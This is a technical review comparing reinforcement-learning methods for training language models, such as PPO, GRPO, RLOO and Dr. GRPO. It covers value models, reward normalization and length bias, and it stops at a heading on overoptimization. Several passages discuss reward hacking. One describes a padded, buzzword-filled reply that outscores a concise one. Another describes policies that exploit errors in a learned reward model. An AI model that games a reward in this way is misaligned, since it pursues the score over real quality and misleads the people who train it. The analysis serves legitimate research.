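PPO's weighted sum of prediction errors, Aₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …, is called generalized advantage estimation. Take a response of three tokens that earns a reward of 1. The value model predicts 0.5 before the first token, 0.4 after it and 0.8 after the second. The errors are −0.1, 0.4 and 0.2, and the first token's advantage depends heavily on λ:

| λ | Advantage of the first token |
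|---|---|
| 0 | −0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 |
| 0.95 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.50 |

Suppose the 0.4 is wrong, and responses that begin with this token succeed 70% of the time. The token's true advantage is then 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. With λ = 0, the estimate is −0.1 every time, and further samples do not help until the value model improves. With λ = 1, the estimate is +0.5 after a success and −0.5 after a failure. It correctly averages 0.2, but with a standard deviation of 0.46.

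If the value model were perfect, lowering λ would add no bias and could remove nearly all the variance. The errors at different tokens would be uncorrelated, so the variance of Aₜ would be the sum of their variances weighted by 1, λ², λ⁴ and so on. For the first of 1,000 tokens with equally variable errors, lowering λ from 1 to 0.95 would cut the variance by 99%.

PPO relies more on the value model as responses get longer. The final reward enters a token's advantage with weight λⁿ, where n is the number of tokens that follow. At λ = 0.95, a common default, that weight is 0.44 for n = 16, 0.05 for n = 60, 0.006 for n = 100 and about 5 × 10⁻²³ for n = 1,000. The training signal for the early tokens of a long solution therefore comes almost entirely from the value model's predictions.

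### The 2024 case against PPO's value model

Ahmadian and colleagues argued that PPO accepts bias to reduce variance, but that variance in RLHF is too low to justify this tradeoff. They trained Pythia-6.9B on the TL;DR summaries and both Pythia-6.9B and Llama-7B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data (HH). They ran both PPO and a version of it called vanilla policy gradient, which keeps the learned baseline but sets λ to 1 and removes clipping. GPT-4 compared each model's answers to 1,000 test prompts with reference answers from the dataset.

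| Method | TL;DR | HH, Pythia | HH, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, k = 4 | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| RLOO, k = 2 | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
| REINFORCE with running average | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| Vanilla policy gradient | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| DPO | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |

Using a value model as a baseline did little harm, but relying on its predictions in place of the reward did a lot. These results are therefore weaker evidence against value models in general than readers often assume. The vanilla version, which used a learned baseline, came within 3 points of REINFORCE on every dataset, and the standard error of a difference is about 2 points. PPO trailed the vanilla version by 3, 7 and 20 points. In a separate test on HH, PPO's reward fell steadily as λ went from 1 to 0.95, 0.5 and 0. Clipping mattered much less. It affected under 5% of the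 loss terms, and removing it helped slightly if at all.

Ahmadian and colleagues' explanation is that the policy starts out well trained. Their Llama model put about 60% of its probability on the most likely next token and more than 90% on the top 16, out of a vocabulary of 32,000. They argue that a policy with so few likely tokens won't produce the unstable updates that make value models necessary in games and robotics.

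That argument is weaker for long responses. The policy gives each possible next token a score, then converts the scores into probabilities. The expected squared gradient of log π with respect to those scores at one step is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities. This is almost exactly 1 for a uniform choice among 32,000 tokens and at most 0.64 for a policy with 60% on the top token. Concentration therefore reduces the amount each token adds, but the total still grows with length. At 0.64 per token, the total is about 38 for a 60-token reply and 6,400 for a 10,000-token solution.

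PPO may also have done badly because its replies were so short. With Llama on HH, they averaged 16 tokens, compared with 61 for RLOO with four samples and 104 for DPO. A 16-token reply will rarely win a comparison on helpfulness, particularly with a judge that favors longer answers. PPO was also tuned over only two learning rates. Its middling place in Google's benchmark doesn't settle whether the value model was responsible for the poor results.

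### Repairing the value model for long solutions

A similar collapse in length occurred on math a year later. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues at ByteDance (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B on competition problems that take thousands of tokens to solve. With the usual PPO settings, responses became shorter soon after training began, and accuracy fell with them. The checker's scores did not depend on length, so the cause had to be in the advantages.

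They traced it to starting the value model from a copy of a reward model. A reward model learns to score finished responses, and it gives text a low score merely for being unfinished. When it is used as a value model, its predictions therefore tend to rise as the response gets longer. Each rise counts as a positive prediction error, so tokens get credit just for coming early in the response, and the policy drifts toward short answers.

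VC-PPO changes PPO in two ways. Before training the policy, it trains the value model on responses from a fixed policy until the model's predictions match the real outcomes. Then, during policy training, it uses λ = 1 for the value model, so that the target is the actual reward, and a λ slightly below 1 for the policy's advantages. The table gives accuracy on AIME, a math competition, with responses limited to about 8,000 tokens.

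| Method | λ for the policy | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.95 | 5.6 |
| GRPO | none | 35.8 |
| VC-PPO | 0.90 | 34.3 |
| VC-PPO | 0.95 | 41.3 |
| VC-PPO | 0.99 | 41.9 |
| VC-PPO | 1.00 | 29.4 |

The last row is the most informative. VC-PPO did worse than GRPO at λ = 1, where the value model serves only as a baseline. It outperformed GRPO only when the policy relied on the value model's predictions, which had hurt PPO on HH.

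With a limit of about 16,000 tokens, VC-PPO scored 48.8 on AIME and GRPO scored 38.9. With 32 attempts per problem, the gap narrowed to one problem in 30 (73.3% against 70.0%). GRPO was slightly ahead on GPQA, a science test (49.4 to 48.8), and the two were level on Codeforces programming problems. The AIME lead also depends on the quality of the GRPO run. DeepSeek had reported 47.0 with GRPO on the same base model, less than 2 points behind VC-PPO, though with different training data.

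Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, extended the method and reached 60 on AIME 2024 with the same base model. They compare this with 5 for ordinary PPO, 47 for DeepSeek's GRPO and 50 for DAPO, a critic-free method that builds on GRPO. Three repeated runs all peaked at 60 or 61. The GRPO and DAPO figures come from earlier reports, however, and VAPO changes seven things at once. Removing them one at a time gave these scores:

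| Change removed from VAPO | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Training the value model first | 11 |
| Separate λ for the value model | 33 |
| λ that depends on response length | 45 |
| Higher upper limit for clipping | 46 |
| Equal weight for every token | 53 |
| Extra loss for imitating correct answers | 54 |
| Several responses per prompt | 55 |

The first three changes concern the value model and matter a great deal to PPO. They may not explain VAPO's lead over DAPO, though, because the other four would work without a value model. Two of those four, the clipping change and the equal token weights, come from DAPO, but the imitation loss does not. Without that loss, VAPO leads DAPO by 4 points, little more than the 3.3 points that one problem is worth on the exam.

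VAPO sets the policy's λ to 1 − 1/(0.05 × length), which gives 0.98 for 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for 10,000. This extends how far ahead each token's training signal reaches, from about 20 tokens to 5% of the response. At such lengths, the final reward reaches the first token with a weight of only about e⁻²⁰, or two billionths, so the training signal for early tokens still comes from the value model alone. The method can therefore work only if the value model's predictions are good, which explains why skipping its initial training was so damaging.

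More recent comparisons also favor value models on math. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) found that methods with a value model learned from fewer samples than methods without one, measured by average accuracy on six math benchmarks. A value model that generates text to reach its estimate did better than the usual kind in the long run. The difference may disappear on short problems. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026), a 3B model trained for 250 steps on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, earned a reward of 0.567 with PPO and 0.575 with GRPO.

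### Reversal or response length

Ordinary PPO lost to the critic-free methods on both verifiable and preference-based tasks, and in at least one experiment on each it lost by producing very short answers. The repaired versions of PPO, VC-PPO and VAPO, have results only on verifiable tasks, so the evidence doesn't show that the ranking of algorithms reverses between the two kinds of task. To show a reversal, someone would have to run VC-PPO or VAPO on chat and find that it loses to RLOO or GRPO.

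The case for a reversal is stronger for the effect of λ. PPO earned the most reward on HH at λ = 1, but that was the worst of the four settings on AIME, scoring 12 points lower than λ = 0.95. However, the value models in the two experiments were very different. For AIME, Yuan and colleagues trained the value model in advance and always computed its targets with λ = 1. Ordinary PPO uses the same λ for the policy's advantages and the value model's targets, so lowering λ makes the policy rely more on the value model and can also make the value model worse.

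Value models looked bad with learned rewards and good with checkers, and noise in the reward is unlikely to explain why. A reward model's score for one response is partly random, and a value model averages over many such scores, so it should help more on preference tasks than on tasks with a nearly exact checker.

Response length fits the results better. Value models made little difference on a short puzzle and helped most on solutions of thousands of tokens, where a single reward at the end gives very little information about which step mattered. If length is the cause, a chat model that reasons at length before replying might also benefit from a repaired value model, while a math model that answers in a few lines might not. An experiment that varied length and reward separately could settle this, but the existing ones vary both together, along with the base model and the amount of tuning.

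### Value models under noisy rewards

*VRPO* (Zhu, Dou and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a direct test because it compares PPO and GRPO on both dialogue and math, with noisy rewards in each. In the dialogues, an assistant had to complete a user's task over several turns, and a learned reward model scored them. For math, the reference answers came from a vote among five of the starting model's own solutions, which is sometimes wrong.

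They also tested VRPO, which is PPO with a value model designed to filter out noise. One addition penalizes the information the value model keeps about its input, forcing it to compress that input and leaving it less capacity to fit noise in the reward. Another adds losses on the most uncertain tokens, using a frozen language-model head to tie the value model's internal features to the meaning of the text.

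On dialogue, an ordinary value model did almost nothing to prevent a collapse in scores. The starting model scored 85.9 on average. By the end of training, PPO had fallen to 40.1 and GRPO to 36.2, and both gave much longer responses. VRPO's response length stayed stable. VRPO's average score is 88.1 in the paper's text but 83.8 at the end of training in a figure caption, so it may have prevented the collapse without improving the model.

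Ordinary PPO failed here because a value model learns to predict the reward it is given, so it can average out random errors but will learn systematic ones. If a reward model overrates long answers, an accurate value model predicts high scores for text that is likely to become a long answer. Tokens that lead to long answers then look valuable well before the response ends.

On math the results depended on the starting model. The averages below cover four math tests and three tests of factual and scientific knowledge.

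| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 22.4 | 34.6 |
| GRPO | 14.4 | 35.2 |
| PPO | 20.6 | 34.6 |
| REINFORCE++ | 18.6 | 36.6 |
| Dr. GRPO | 23.7 | 36.6 |
| VRPO | 25.1 | 38.1 |

With the weaker model, PPO lost far less than GRPO. It scored 67.4 on MATH-500, a test of 500 competition problems, while GRPO scored 50.4, a difference well beyond sampling error. With the stronger model, GRPO led 89.2 to 86.4, which could be chance. PPO's advantage over GRPO is poor evidence that the value model helps, because Dr. GRPO also has no value model and beat PPO with both starting models. Dr. GRPO differs from GRPO by omitting the division by the standard deviation and the averaging over response length.

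Ahmadian and colleagues had also tested noise by adding random numbers to the reward model's scores. RLOO's reward fell less than that of RAFT, a method that imitates the best of several samples. They did not include PPO in this test, so it does not show whether a value model would have helped.

### REINFORCE++ and agent tasks

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE++*, looked for a better baseline without a value model. The basic version can work with one response per prompt. It subtracts the KL penalty from the reward, then subtracts the average over the whole training batch and divides by the batch's standard deviation. A second version, for harder tasks, first subtracts the average reward of the responses to the same prompt:

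Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − group mean), then Aᵢ ← (Aᵢ − batch mean)/(batch standard deviation).

The basic version's baseline ignores how hard each prompt is, which corresponds to the 0.25 row in the earlier table. But for the same number of responses, it can cover four times as many prompts as a method that samples four responses to each. This seems to be a fair trade on chat. Hu and colleagues trained an 8B Llama model with a reward model fitted to about 700,000 human preferences and tested it on Arena-Hard. REINFORCE++ scored 46.7 with one response per prompt. With four responses per prompt, GRPO scored 46.8 and RLOO scored 44.6. The comparison did not include PPO.

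On math, with several responses per prompt, REINFORCE++ beat GRPO by about 2 points on AIME 2024 but lost by 1 on MATH-500. The largest reported gap is doubtful. After training on 30 problems, GRPO reportedly solved 0.4% of AIME 2025 within 16 attempts, while REINFORCE++ solved 40.0%. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so solving just one would give 3.3%. If GRPO's 0.4 were a fraction rather than a percentage, the two scores would be identical.

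A value model should help most on agent tasks, where an agent takes many actions, such as searching, clicking or running code, and often gets one score at the end. *AgentGym-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides a framework for training agents on web navigation, search, games, simulated physical tasks and science experiments, using PPO, GRPO, RLOO or REINFORCE++. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) cites evidence from ordinary reinforcement learning that group averages usually can't replace a value model, but adds that PPO and even REINFORCE do unexpectedly well on language models.

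Hu and colleagues' results don't support that expectation. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to solve competition problems by writing and running Python code. The table shows average accuracy over 32 attempts.

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | HMMT 2024 | CMIMC | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE++, second version | 30.8 | 27.2 | 17.9 | 19.0 | 25.6 | 24.1 |
| GRPO | 31.7 | 21.9 | 17.0 | 17.7 | 24.7 | 22.6 |
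| PPO | 30.2 | 21.7 | 15.0 | 18.4 | 24.0 | 21.9 |

PPO came last by a small margin. Most of REINFORCE++'s lead over GRPO comes from AIME 2025, and its lead on the other four tests averages 0.6 points. The comparison doesn't include VC-PPO or VAPO, which repair the value model, so it doesn't show whether doing so would have improved PPO's result.

Two other studies improved on GRPO by changing its baseline. *BV-Blend* (Chang, Wu and Chang, 2026) mixes the group's statistics with a record of past rewards on similar prompts, so that the model can learn even from prompts on which every response fails. The record works like a crude value model that needs no training. A 7B model trained this way averaged 51.7 on math, compared with 45.5 in the paper's own GRPO run.

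In *MM-Doc-R1*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained agents to search long documents and answer questions about them. They object that GRPO compares every action with the average reward from the starting point, even after the agents' attempts have diverged. They instead used an average that gives more weight to attempts with similar content, and report gains over GRPO of 6.1% with a 4B model and 5.0% with an 8B model.

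GRPO's average predicts the reward poorly late in a task. The derivation above implies that this raises the variance of the updates without changing their average direction, although Lin and colleagues describe their baseline as a correction of bias. Their baseline can itself introduce bias, because it depends on the content of the response being evaluated. As with VC-PPO on long math solutions, accepting some bias for a better-informed baseline seems to have helped.

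## GRPO's normalization under exact and noisy rewards

Removing GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation is a one-line change, so it allows a cleaner comparison of math and chat than replacing the whole algorithm does. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made this change on both and argue that the division hurts when a noisy reward model scores the responses but makes little difference when a program checks the answers.

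### What the division does

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposed dropping GRPO's division by the standard deviation of each group's rewards for math, as part of Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"). Dr. GRPO drops the division because it gives extra weight to problems the policy almost always or almost never solves, an effect known as difficulty bias.

If the policy solves a problem with probability p, its 0-or-1 rewards have a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). In a large group, the average update is then

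∇p / √(p(1 − p)),

where ∇p is the direction that raises p fastest. Without the division, the update is just ∇p. The division therefore multiplies it by 2 at p = 0.5, by 3.3 at p = 0.1 or 0.9, and by 10 at p = 0.01 or 0.99. "Bias" is a slightly misleading word for this, because GRPO still pushes every success rate up. By the formula, it maximizes the average of 2 arcsin(√p) over the problems instead of the average of p. Someone who mainly wants progress on very hard problems might prefer that.

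Li and colleagues treat each reward-model score as true quality plus a random error with variance τ². The variance of a group's scores is then roughly τ² plus the variance in true quality. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of these scores, so every prompt's advantages have the same typical size, whether its responses differ in quality or their scores differ only because of noise.

In the earlier example, a checker's rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0 gave advantages of +1 and −1. Reward-model scores of 2.03, 2.01, 1.99 and 1.97 give advantages of about 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Scores of 3.5, 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5 give the same advantages, although they are 50 times as far apart. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people would prefer the best response to the worst 95% of the time in the widely spaced group but only 51.5% of the time in the closely spaced one, yet GRPO weights both groups equally when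 it updates the policy.

Suppose a batch has two prompts, each with a noise variance of 0.1, and true quality has a variance of 1 on prompt A and 0.01 on prompt B. Without division by the standard deviation, quality contributes 1.01 to the squared advantages and noise contributes 0.2, a ratio of about five to one. Dividing gives both prompts equal weight, even though 91% of prompt B's variance is noise, and the ratio falls to one to one.

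Dividing by the standard deviation leaves the ratio of signal to noise within each prompt unchanged, but it reweights the prompts, which can be useful. If the reward model is erratic on some prompts, its scores there will be widely spread, and the division will shrink those prompts' influence. The case for dropping the division is therefore strongest when the noise is about equally large on every prompt.

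### The test on chat and math

For chat, Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 WildChat prompts, with eight responses per prompt. Their reward model was Athene-RM-8B, which Lanchantin and colleagues had also used. Both versions of GRPO averaged the loss over all tokens, so only the division differed. They repeated the comparison with two rewards that multiply the quality score by a measure of diversity, based either on unusual word sequences or on meaning. Their own method, DARLING, uses the meaning-based reward and omits the division.

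Each cell below gives the score with the division, then without it. AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled win rates. The last column shows the number of responses with distinct meanings on NoveltyBench, a test of variety.

| Reward | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard, creative writing | Distinct responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 48.7 → 52.6 | 61.1 → 68.1 | 2.08 → 2.28 |
| Quality × unusual word sequences | 48.5 → 53.8 | 65.3 → 71.9 | 2.79 → 3.59 |
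| Quality × diverse meanings | 51.6 → 55.2 | 69.7 → 68.8 | 3.35 → 5.49 |

Removing the division raised the AlpacaEval score in all three comparisons and the Arena-Hard score in two. With 805 prompts, each AlpacaEval difference has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so only the 5.3-point gain in the middle row would be significant on its own. The average gain of 4.2 points is about three times its own standard error if the errors in the three comparisons are independent.

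That calculation accounts only for variation from the choice of test prompts. Li and colleagues trained one model per condition, so the chat result depends on six runs in three pairs. By chance alone, the differences in all three pairs would have the same sign one time in four.

For math, they trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 10,000 problems with a checker's 0-or-1 reward and tested it on four sets of competition problems. Average accuracy was 23.4% with the division and 23.5% without it. The share of problems solved at least once in 128 attempts was 53.4% in both cases. Scores on individual tests changed slightly, with AIME 2025 rising by 1.6 points and OlympiadBench falling by 0.9. The paper reports only one such comparison for math.

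The same design change therefore helped on chat and had almost no effect on math. The effect differed in size but did not reverse. The base model and the KL penalty also changed between the two tasks, so the reward may not be the only cause of the difference.

Even if the reward is the cause, the noise in it may not be. With eight responses and rewards of 0 or 1, any group that contains both right and wrong answers has a standard deviation between 0.33 and 0.5, so dividing by it can change one prompt's weight relative to another's by a factor of 1.5 at most. The standard deviation of reward-model scores has no such limit, as the two groups of scores above show.

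The remaining effect on math is mostly a change in the overall size of the updates. AdamW, the usual optimizer, cancels much of that change because it divides each weight's update by a running average of its recent gradient size. *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning* (Fontana, Simoni and colleagues) lists interactions with AdamW among the properties shared by all the GRPO-style methods it analyzes.

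Work on forecasting suggests that GRPO's division by the standard deviation can matter even without a noisy reward model. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained models to give probabilities for real events, with rewards based on the actual outcomes. A confident forecast usually gains a little and occasionally loses a lot. Dividing by the standard deviation of each question's rewards shrinks the rare large losses, which can encourage overconfidence, so the paper also tested GRPO without the division.

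Dividing by the standard deviation can also make training less stable on math. In *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3 models on easy and hard problems with batch-wide normalization. Removing the standard deviation made training more stable on easy problems, where almost every response soon earned the same reward, so the divisor became tiny. It made little difference on hard problems.

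They also found that subtracting the group's mean and dividing by the batch's standard deviation worked better than using the group's standard deviation. The REINFORCE++ version for harder tasks does much the same. Using the same divisor for every prompt in the batch keeps the size of the updates steady without giving extra weight to prompts whose scores are close together.

These results affect how to read the comparison by Lanchantin and colleagues, whose GRPO omitted the division on both tasks. On AlpacaEval with GPT-4o as judge, it trailed online DPO by 3.7 points. If the division lowers chat scores by about 4 points and doesn't affect math, standard GRPO would have trailed by nearly 8 points on chat and stayed level on math. Whether GRPO's math results transfer to chat may therefore depend on which version of GRPO a study runs.

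### Prompts whose responses score alike

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, derived a limit on how much a prompt can influence the policy. The update for a prompt is the average of each response's advantage multiplied by ∇ log π. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, such an average can't be larger than the root mean square of the advantages times the root mean square of the gradients. When the advantage is simply the reward minus the group's mean, this gives

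size of update ≤ C · √Var(R | x),

where Var(R | x) is the variance of the rewards for prompt x and C is the typical size of ∇ log π. A prompt whose responses all score nearly alike can therefore have little effect. The same step applied to GRPO shows what the division removes. After the division, the root mean square of the advantages is always 1, so the limit is C however close the scores are.

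The researchers sorted training prompts into six groups by reward variance and measured the gradients in each. The gradient from the reward grew with the variance, but it was still substantial near zero variance, where it carried almost no useful information. The gradient from the KL and entropy terms was about the same size in every group. When few prompts have much reward variance, those terms dominate training, and the agents learn to write reasoning that looks varied but ignores the input.

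The paper's remedy is to rank the prompts in each batch by reward variance and keep the top ones until they account for a set share of the total. If GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation were the main problem, this filter should help GRPO more than Dr. GRPO. Across four tasks with Qwen2.5-3B, the filter raised GRPO's average success rate by 2.4 points, calculated from the individual task scores (the paper reports 3.7), and Dr. GRPO's by 0.8. But it raised PPO's by 6.9, even though PPO doesn't do this division.

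The unfiltered scores give a stronger reason not to drop the division everywhere. On FrozenLake, a navigation game in which the agent sometimes slips in a random direction, GRPO reached 70.9% and Dr. GRPO reached 23.2%. On the other three tasks, the two methods scored within 1 point of each other.

Luck makes FrozenLake's 0-or-1 reward noisy, yet Dr. GRPO, which drops the division by the standard deviation, did much worse there than GRPO, so a noisy reward doesn't reliably predict that dropping the division will help. The likely reason for the result is that successes are rare early in training. When one attempt in 16 succeeds, its advantage is 3.87 with the division and 0.94 without it, while the KL and entropy terms stay the same size. Without the division, the reward may have been too weak to overcome those terms. However, Dr. GRPO also changes how the loss treats length, so this comparison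 doesn't isolate the effect of the division.

### Correcting for flipped rewards

Suppose a grader gives a reward of 1 to a share ρ₊ of wrong answers and a reward of 0 to a share ρ₋ of correct ones. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, replace each observed reward r with

(r − ρ₊) / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋).

If ρ₊ = 0.1 and ρ₋ = 0.2, a reward of 1 becomes 1.29 and a reward of 0 becomes −0.14. On average, a correct answer then earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, as with a perfect grader.

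Standard GRPO cancels this correction. The correction shifts and stretches all rewards in a group by the same amounts, and subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation undoes both. The researchers therefore also change the divisor. They subtract the variance that the random flips add from the variance of the corrected rewards, then divide by the square root of the result.

They tested this on GSM8K with two learned reward models, converting the scores to 0 or 1 and estimating the error rates on a fifth of the training data. These are the accuracies for Qwen3-0.6B.

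| Method | Llama3.1-8B reward model | AceMath-7B reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | 72.6 | 70.9 |
| Dr. GRPO, corrected rewards | 74.9 | 73.2 |
| GRPO | 76.5 | 72.4 |
| GRPO, corrected rewards only | 72.8 | 73.1 |
| GRPO, corrected rewards and divisor | 79.1 | 75.2 |

The third and fourth rows should match, because by the researchers' own algebra GRPO cancels the correction and the two versions compute identical advantages. Yet their scores differ by 3.7 points with the Llama reward model. The researchers read this drop as evidence that the divisor needs correcting too, but it is better read as a measure of how much two runs can differ by chance. This difference is larger than the gain from the full correction in either column.

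The evidence is more consistent for Dr. GRPO. The correction raised accuracy in all 22 reported comparisons, which cover artificial noise and real reward models on math and code. The largest gain with a real reward model was on GSM8K, where Llama-3.2-1B improved from 52.5% to 59.2%. The gains on code were 1.5 and 0.1 points.

These gains may come from scaling up the advantages rather than from removing noise. El Mansouri and colleagues estimate one pair of error rates for the whole dataset, so in Dr. GRPO the correction multiplies every advantage by the same constant, 1.7 for the AceMath model and 2.2 for the Llama model. This is equivalent to raising the learning rate and weakening the KL penalty, which a developer could do without estimating any error rates. This explanation fits especially well with Llama-3.2-1B scoring 71.0% with the correction under light artificial noise, but only 65.7%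 when trained on noise-free rewards.

The table also compares GRPO with Dr. GRPO, which omits the division. Without any correction, GRPO scored higher than Dr. GRPO with both reward models, even though the rewards were noisy. Zhu and colleagues found the opposite on math with noisy reference answers, where Dr. GRPO beat GRPO from both starting models. Neither result is a fair test of the argument about small score differences, because converting the scores to 0 or 1 removes those differences before GRPO can magnify them.

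### Outliers and uncertain scores

A reward model can also fail by giving one response far too high a score. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a prompt that asks for a brief, practical tip. A concise, useful reply scores 8.0, while a long reply full of bold text and buzzwords scores 20.0. The long reply raises the mean of the four scores to 9.0, so GRPO gives the concise reply an advantage of −0.15 and the long one +1.66.

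Dropping the division would not help here, because the advantages would become −1 and +11 and this prompt would outweigh most others in the batch. The division limits the damage by capping each response's advantage at √(k − 1) in a group of k, or 1.73 in a group of four.

Their method, UARM, trains the reward model to predict a range for each score instead of a single number. A wide range means the model is unsure, and its width provides an estimate of the noise variance nᵢ for response i. Subtracting the group's average noise variance from the variance of its scores leaves an estimate s of the variance due to real differences. The advantage becomes

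Aᵢ = s/(s + nᵢ) · (rᵢ − mean)/√s.

If the noise variance of a response is nine times s, the first factor cuts its advantage to a tenth. If a group's scores differ only by noise, s is close to zero and so are all the advantages, as they should be for scores like 2.03, 2.01, 1.99 and 1.97. The formula still subtracts the ordinary mean, so in the example the concise reply would score below 9.0 and be penalized, although the padded one would lose most of its advantage.

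This has not yet been shown to work in a trained policy. The abstract reports less reward hacking and better alignment, but the experiments only measure how well the reward model predicts ratings on the half of the test examples where it is most certain. On those examples, UARM explained 54% of the variance in ratings on HelpSteer, 79% on UltraFeedback and 98.5% on PKU-SafeRLHF, compared with 53%, 77% and 95.5% for the best alternatives. The paper leaves broader tests of online RLHF to future work.

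*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) takes a related approach but builds on Dr. GRPO. It calculates how far the reward model's weights would have to change before a response's advantage switched sign. A simple formula gives that distance exactly when the division is left out, but keeping the division requires an approximation that takes more computation.

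### Several rewards at once

Dropping the division failed most clearly on a task with two rewards. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to call software tools. One reward, from −3 to 3, measured whether the model called the right tools with the right inputs. The other was 1 if the output followed the required format and 0 if it didn't. They averaged the results over five runs.

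| Method | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

An average of 0% means that none of the five runs learned the format, so this result is better replicated than the chat result in favor of dropping the division. A likely cause is the difference in scale between the two rewards. If four responses call the tools equally well and only one has the right format, their total rewards have a standard deviation of 0.43. If their format is the same but two score 3 for correctness and two score −3, the standard deviation is 3. Without the division, the training signal for format is therefore about seven times weaker than the signal for tool use, while dividing makes them equally strong. Division amplifies small differences in reward, whether they are noise in a reward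 model's scores or a real difference in format.

GDPO normalizes each reward separately, adds them, and then normalizes the sum over the whole batch. This keeps information that GRPO loses. GRPO gives two responses the same pair of advantages whether their total rewards are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2. GDPO gives a stronger update in the second case when the total of 2 reflects success on both rewards.

All of these rewards came from rules, so the study doesn't show what would happen with human preferences. But a chat recipe that adds a safety score to a helpfulness score would have the same problem if their scales differed. Normalizing each score separately could solve it but might magnify the noise in each. Rescaling each score by a fixed factor before training would avoid that risk.

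### Averaging over response length

Dr. GRPO also removes GRPO's averaging over the tokens of each response. For a wrong answer with an advantage of −1, the averaging penalizes each token by 0.01 if the answer has 100 tokens but by only 0.001 if it has 1,000. Similarly, short correct answers get a larger reward per token than long ones. The policy should therefore learn to write shorter correct answers and longer wrong ones.

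*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* reports that when Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained on competition math, GRPO's responses kept growing after its reward had leveled off. Dr. GRPO's responses did not, and its wrong answers were much shorter. Dr. GRPO removes both normalization terms, so the experiment doesn't show which one caused the difference. All five open-source PPO implementations that the researchers checked also average over length, although PPO's formula doesn't. Comparisons of PPO and GRPO may therefore share this bias.

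Other work disagrees about how much the length bias matters. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) also found longer outputs when training included both correct and incorrect responses. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the effects of right and wrong answers roughly balance in GRPO, and that the bias is much stronger in GSPO, a variant that clips whole responses. Verma still recommends Dr. GRPO when responses get longer but accuracy doesn't improve.

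This bias can combine with a reward model's preference for long answers. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) found that reward models' confidence was near zero on most of their training comparisons, and that their confident predictions, including wrong ones, tended to favor the longer answer. The table shows how the two biases would interact for four replies, two good and two poor. The fair reward depends only on quality, while the biased one raises the advantage by 0.5 for long replies and lowers it by 0.5 for short ones.

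| Reply | Fair advantage | Per token | Biased advantage | Per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 400 tokens | +1.0 | +0.0025 | +1.5 | +0.00375 |
| Good, 100 tokens | +1.0 | +0.0100 | +0.5 | +0.00500 |
| Poor, 400 tokens | −1.0 | −0.0025 | −0.5 | −0.00125 |
| Poor, 100 tokens | −1.0 | −0.0100 | −1.5 | −0.01500 |

The two biases reinforce each other among the poor replies, where the short reply's penalty per token is 12 times the long one's, compared with 4 times from the averaging alone and 3 times from the reward model alone. Among the good replies, the biases oppose each other, and the short reply still gets slightly more credit per token. The combination should therefore be most harmful when the policy produces many poor replies.

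Averaging also affects words that all replies share. If all four begin with the same phrase, its tokens should get no net push, because the advantages sum to zero. With the biased reward, the per-token values sum to −0.0075, so the phrase becomes less likely even though it had nothing to do with the scores. Fontana and colleagues identify this kind of bias on shared openings as a general result of weighting responses unequally.

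Dividing by the standard deviation can make a length preference worse. When a group's replies are about equally good, length may account for most of the small differences in their scores, and the division scales those differences up to full-sized advantages. Unlike random noise, this error pushes in the same direction across prompts, so it doesn't average out.

Removing the length averaging may still be a mistake for chat models. In math experiments, Liu, Liu and colleagues found that weighting every token equally helped base models, but averaging within each response usually worked better for Qwen3-8B after alignment training. Preference training normally starts from a model that has already had some instruction training, which may be closer to the aligned Qwen3-8B than to a base model.

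## Overoptimization: when a stronger optimizer gives a worse model

An algorithm that raises the reward faster is better when a program checks answers correctly, but with a learned reward it can produce a worse model than a slower algorithm does, because some of the extra reward may come from the reward model's errors.

Random noise in the scores can't cause such a reversal by itself. Suppose each score is a response's true quality plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that one extra point of score then brings, on average, this much extra quality:

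variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise).

If the two variances are equal, half of every gain in score is real. The algorithm that gains more score still produces the better model, but its real lead is half its lead in score. The order can reverse only if the errors grow as the policy moves. For example, a reward model may have learned from ordinary answers that longer is better, and keep scoring longer answers higher even after the extra length has stopped helping.

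### Measuring the decline

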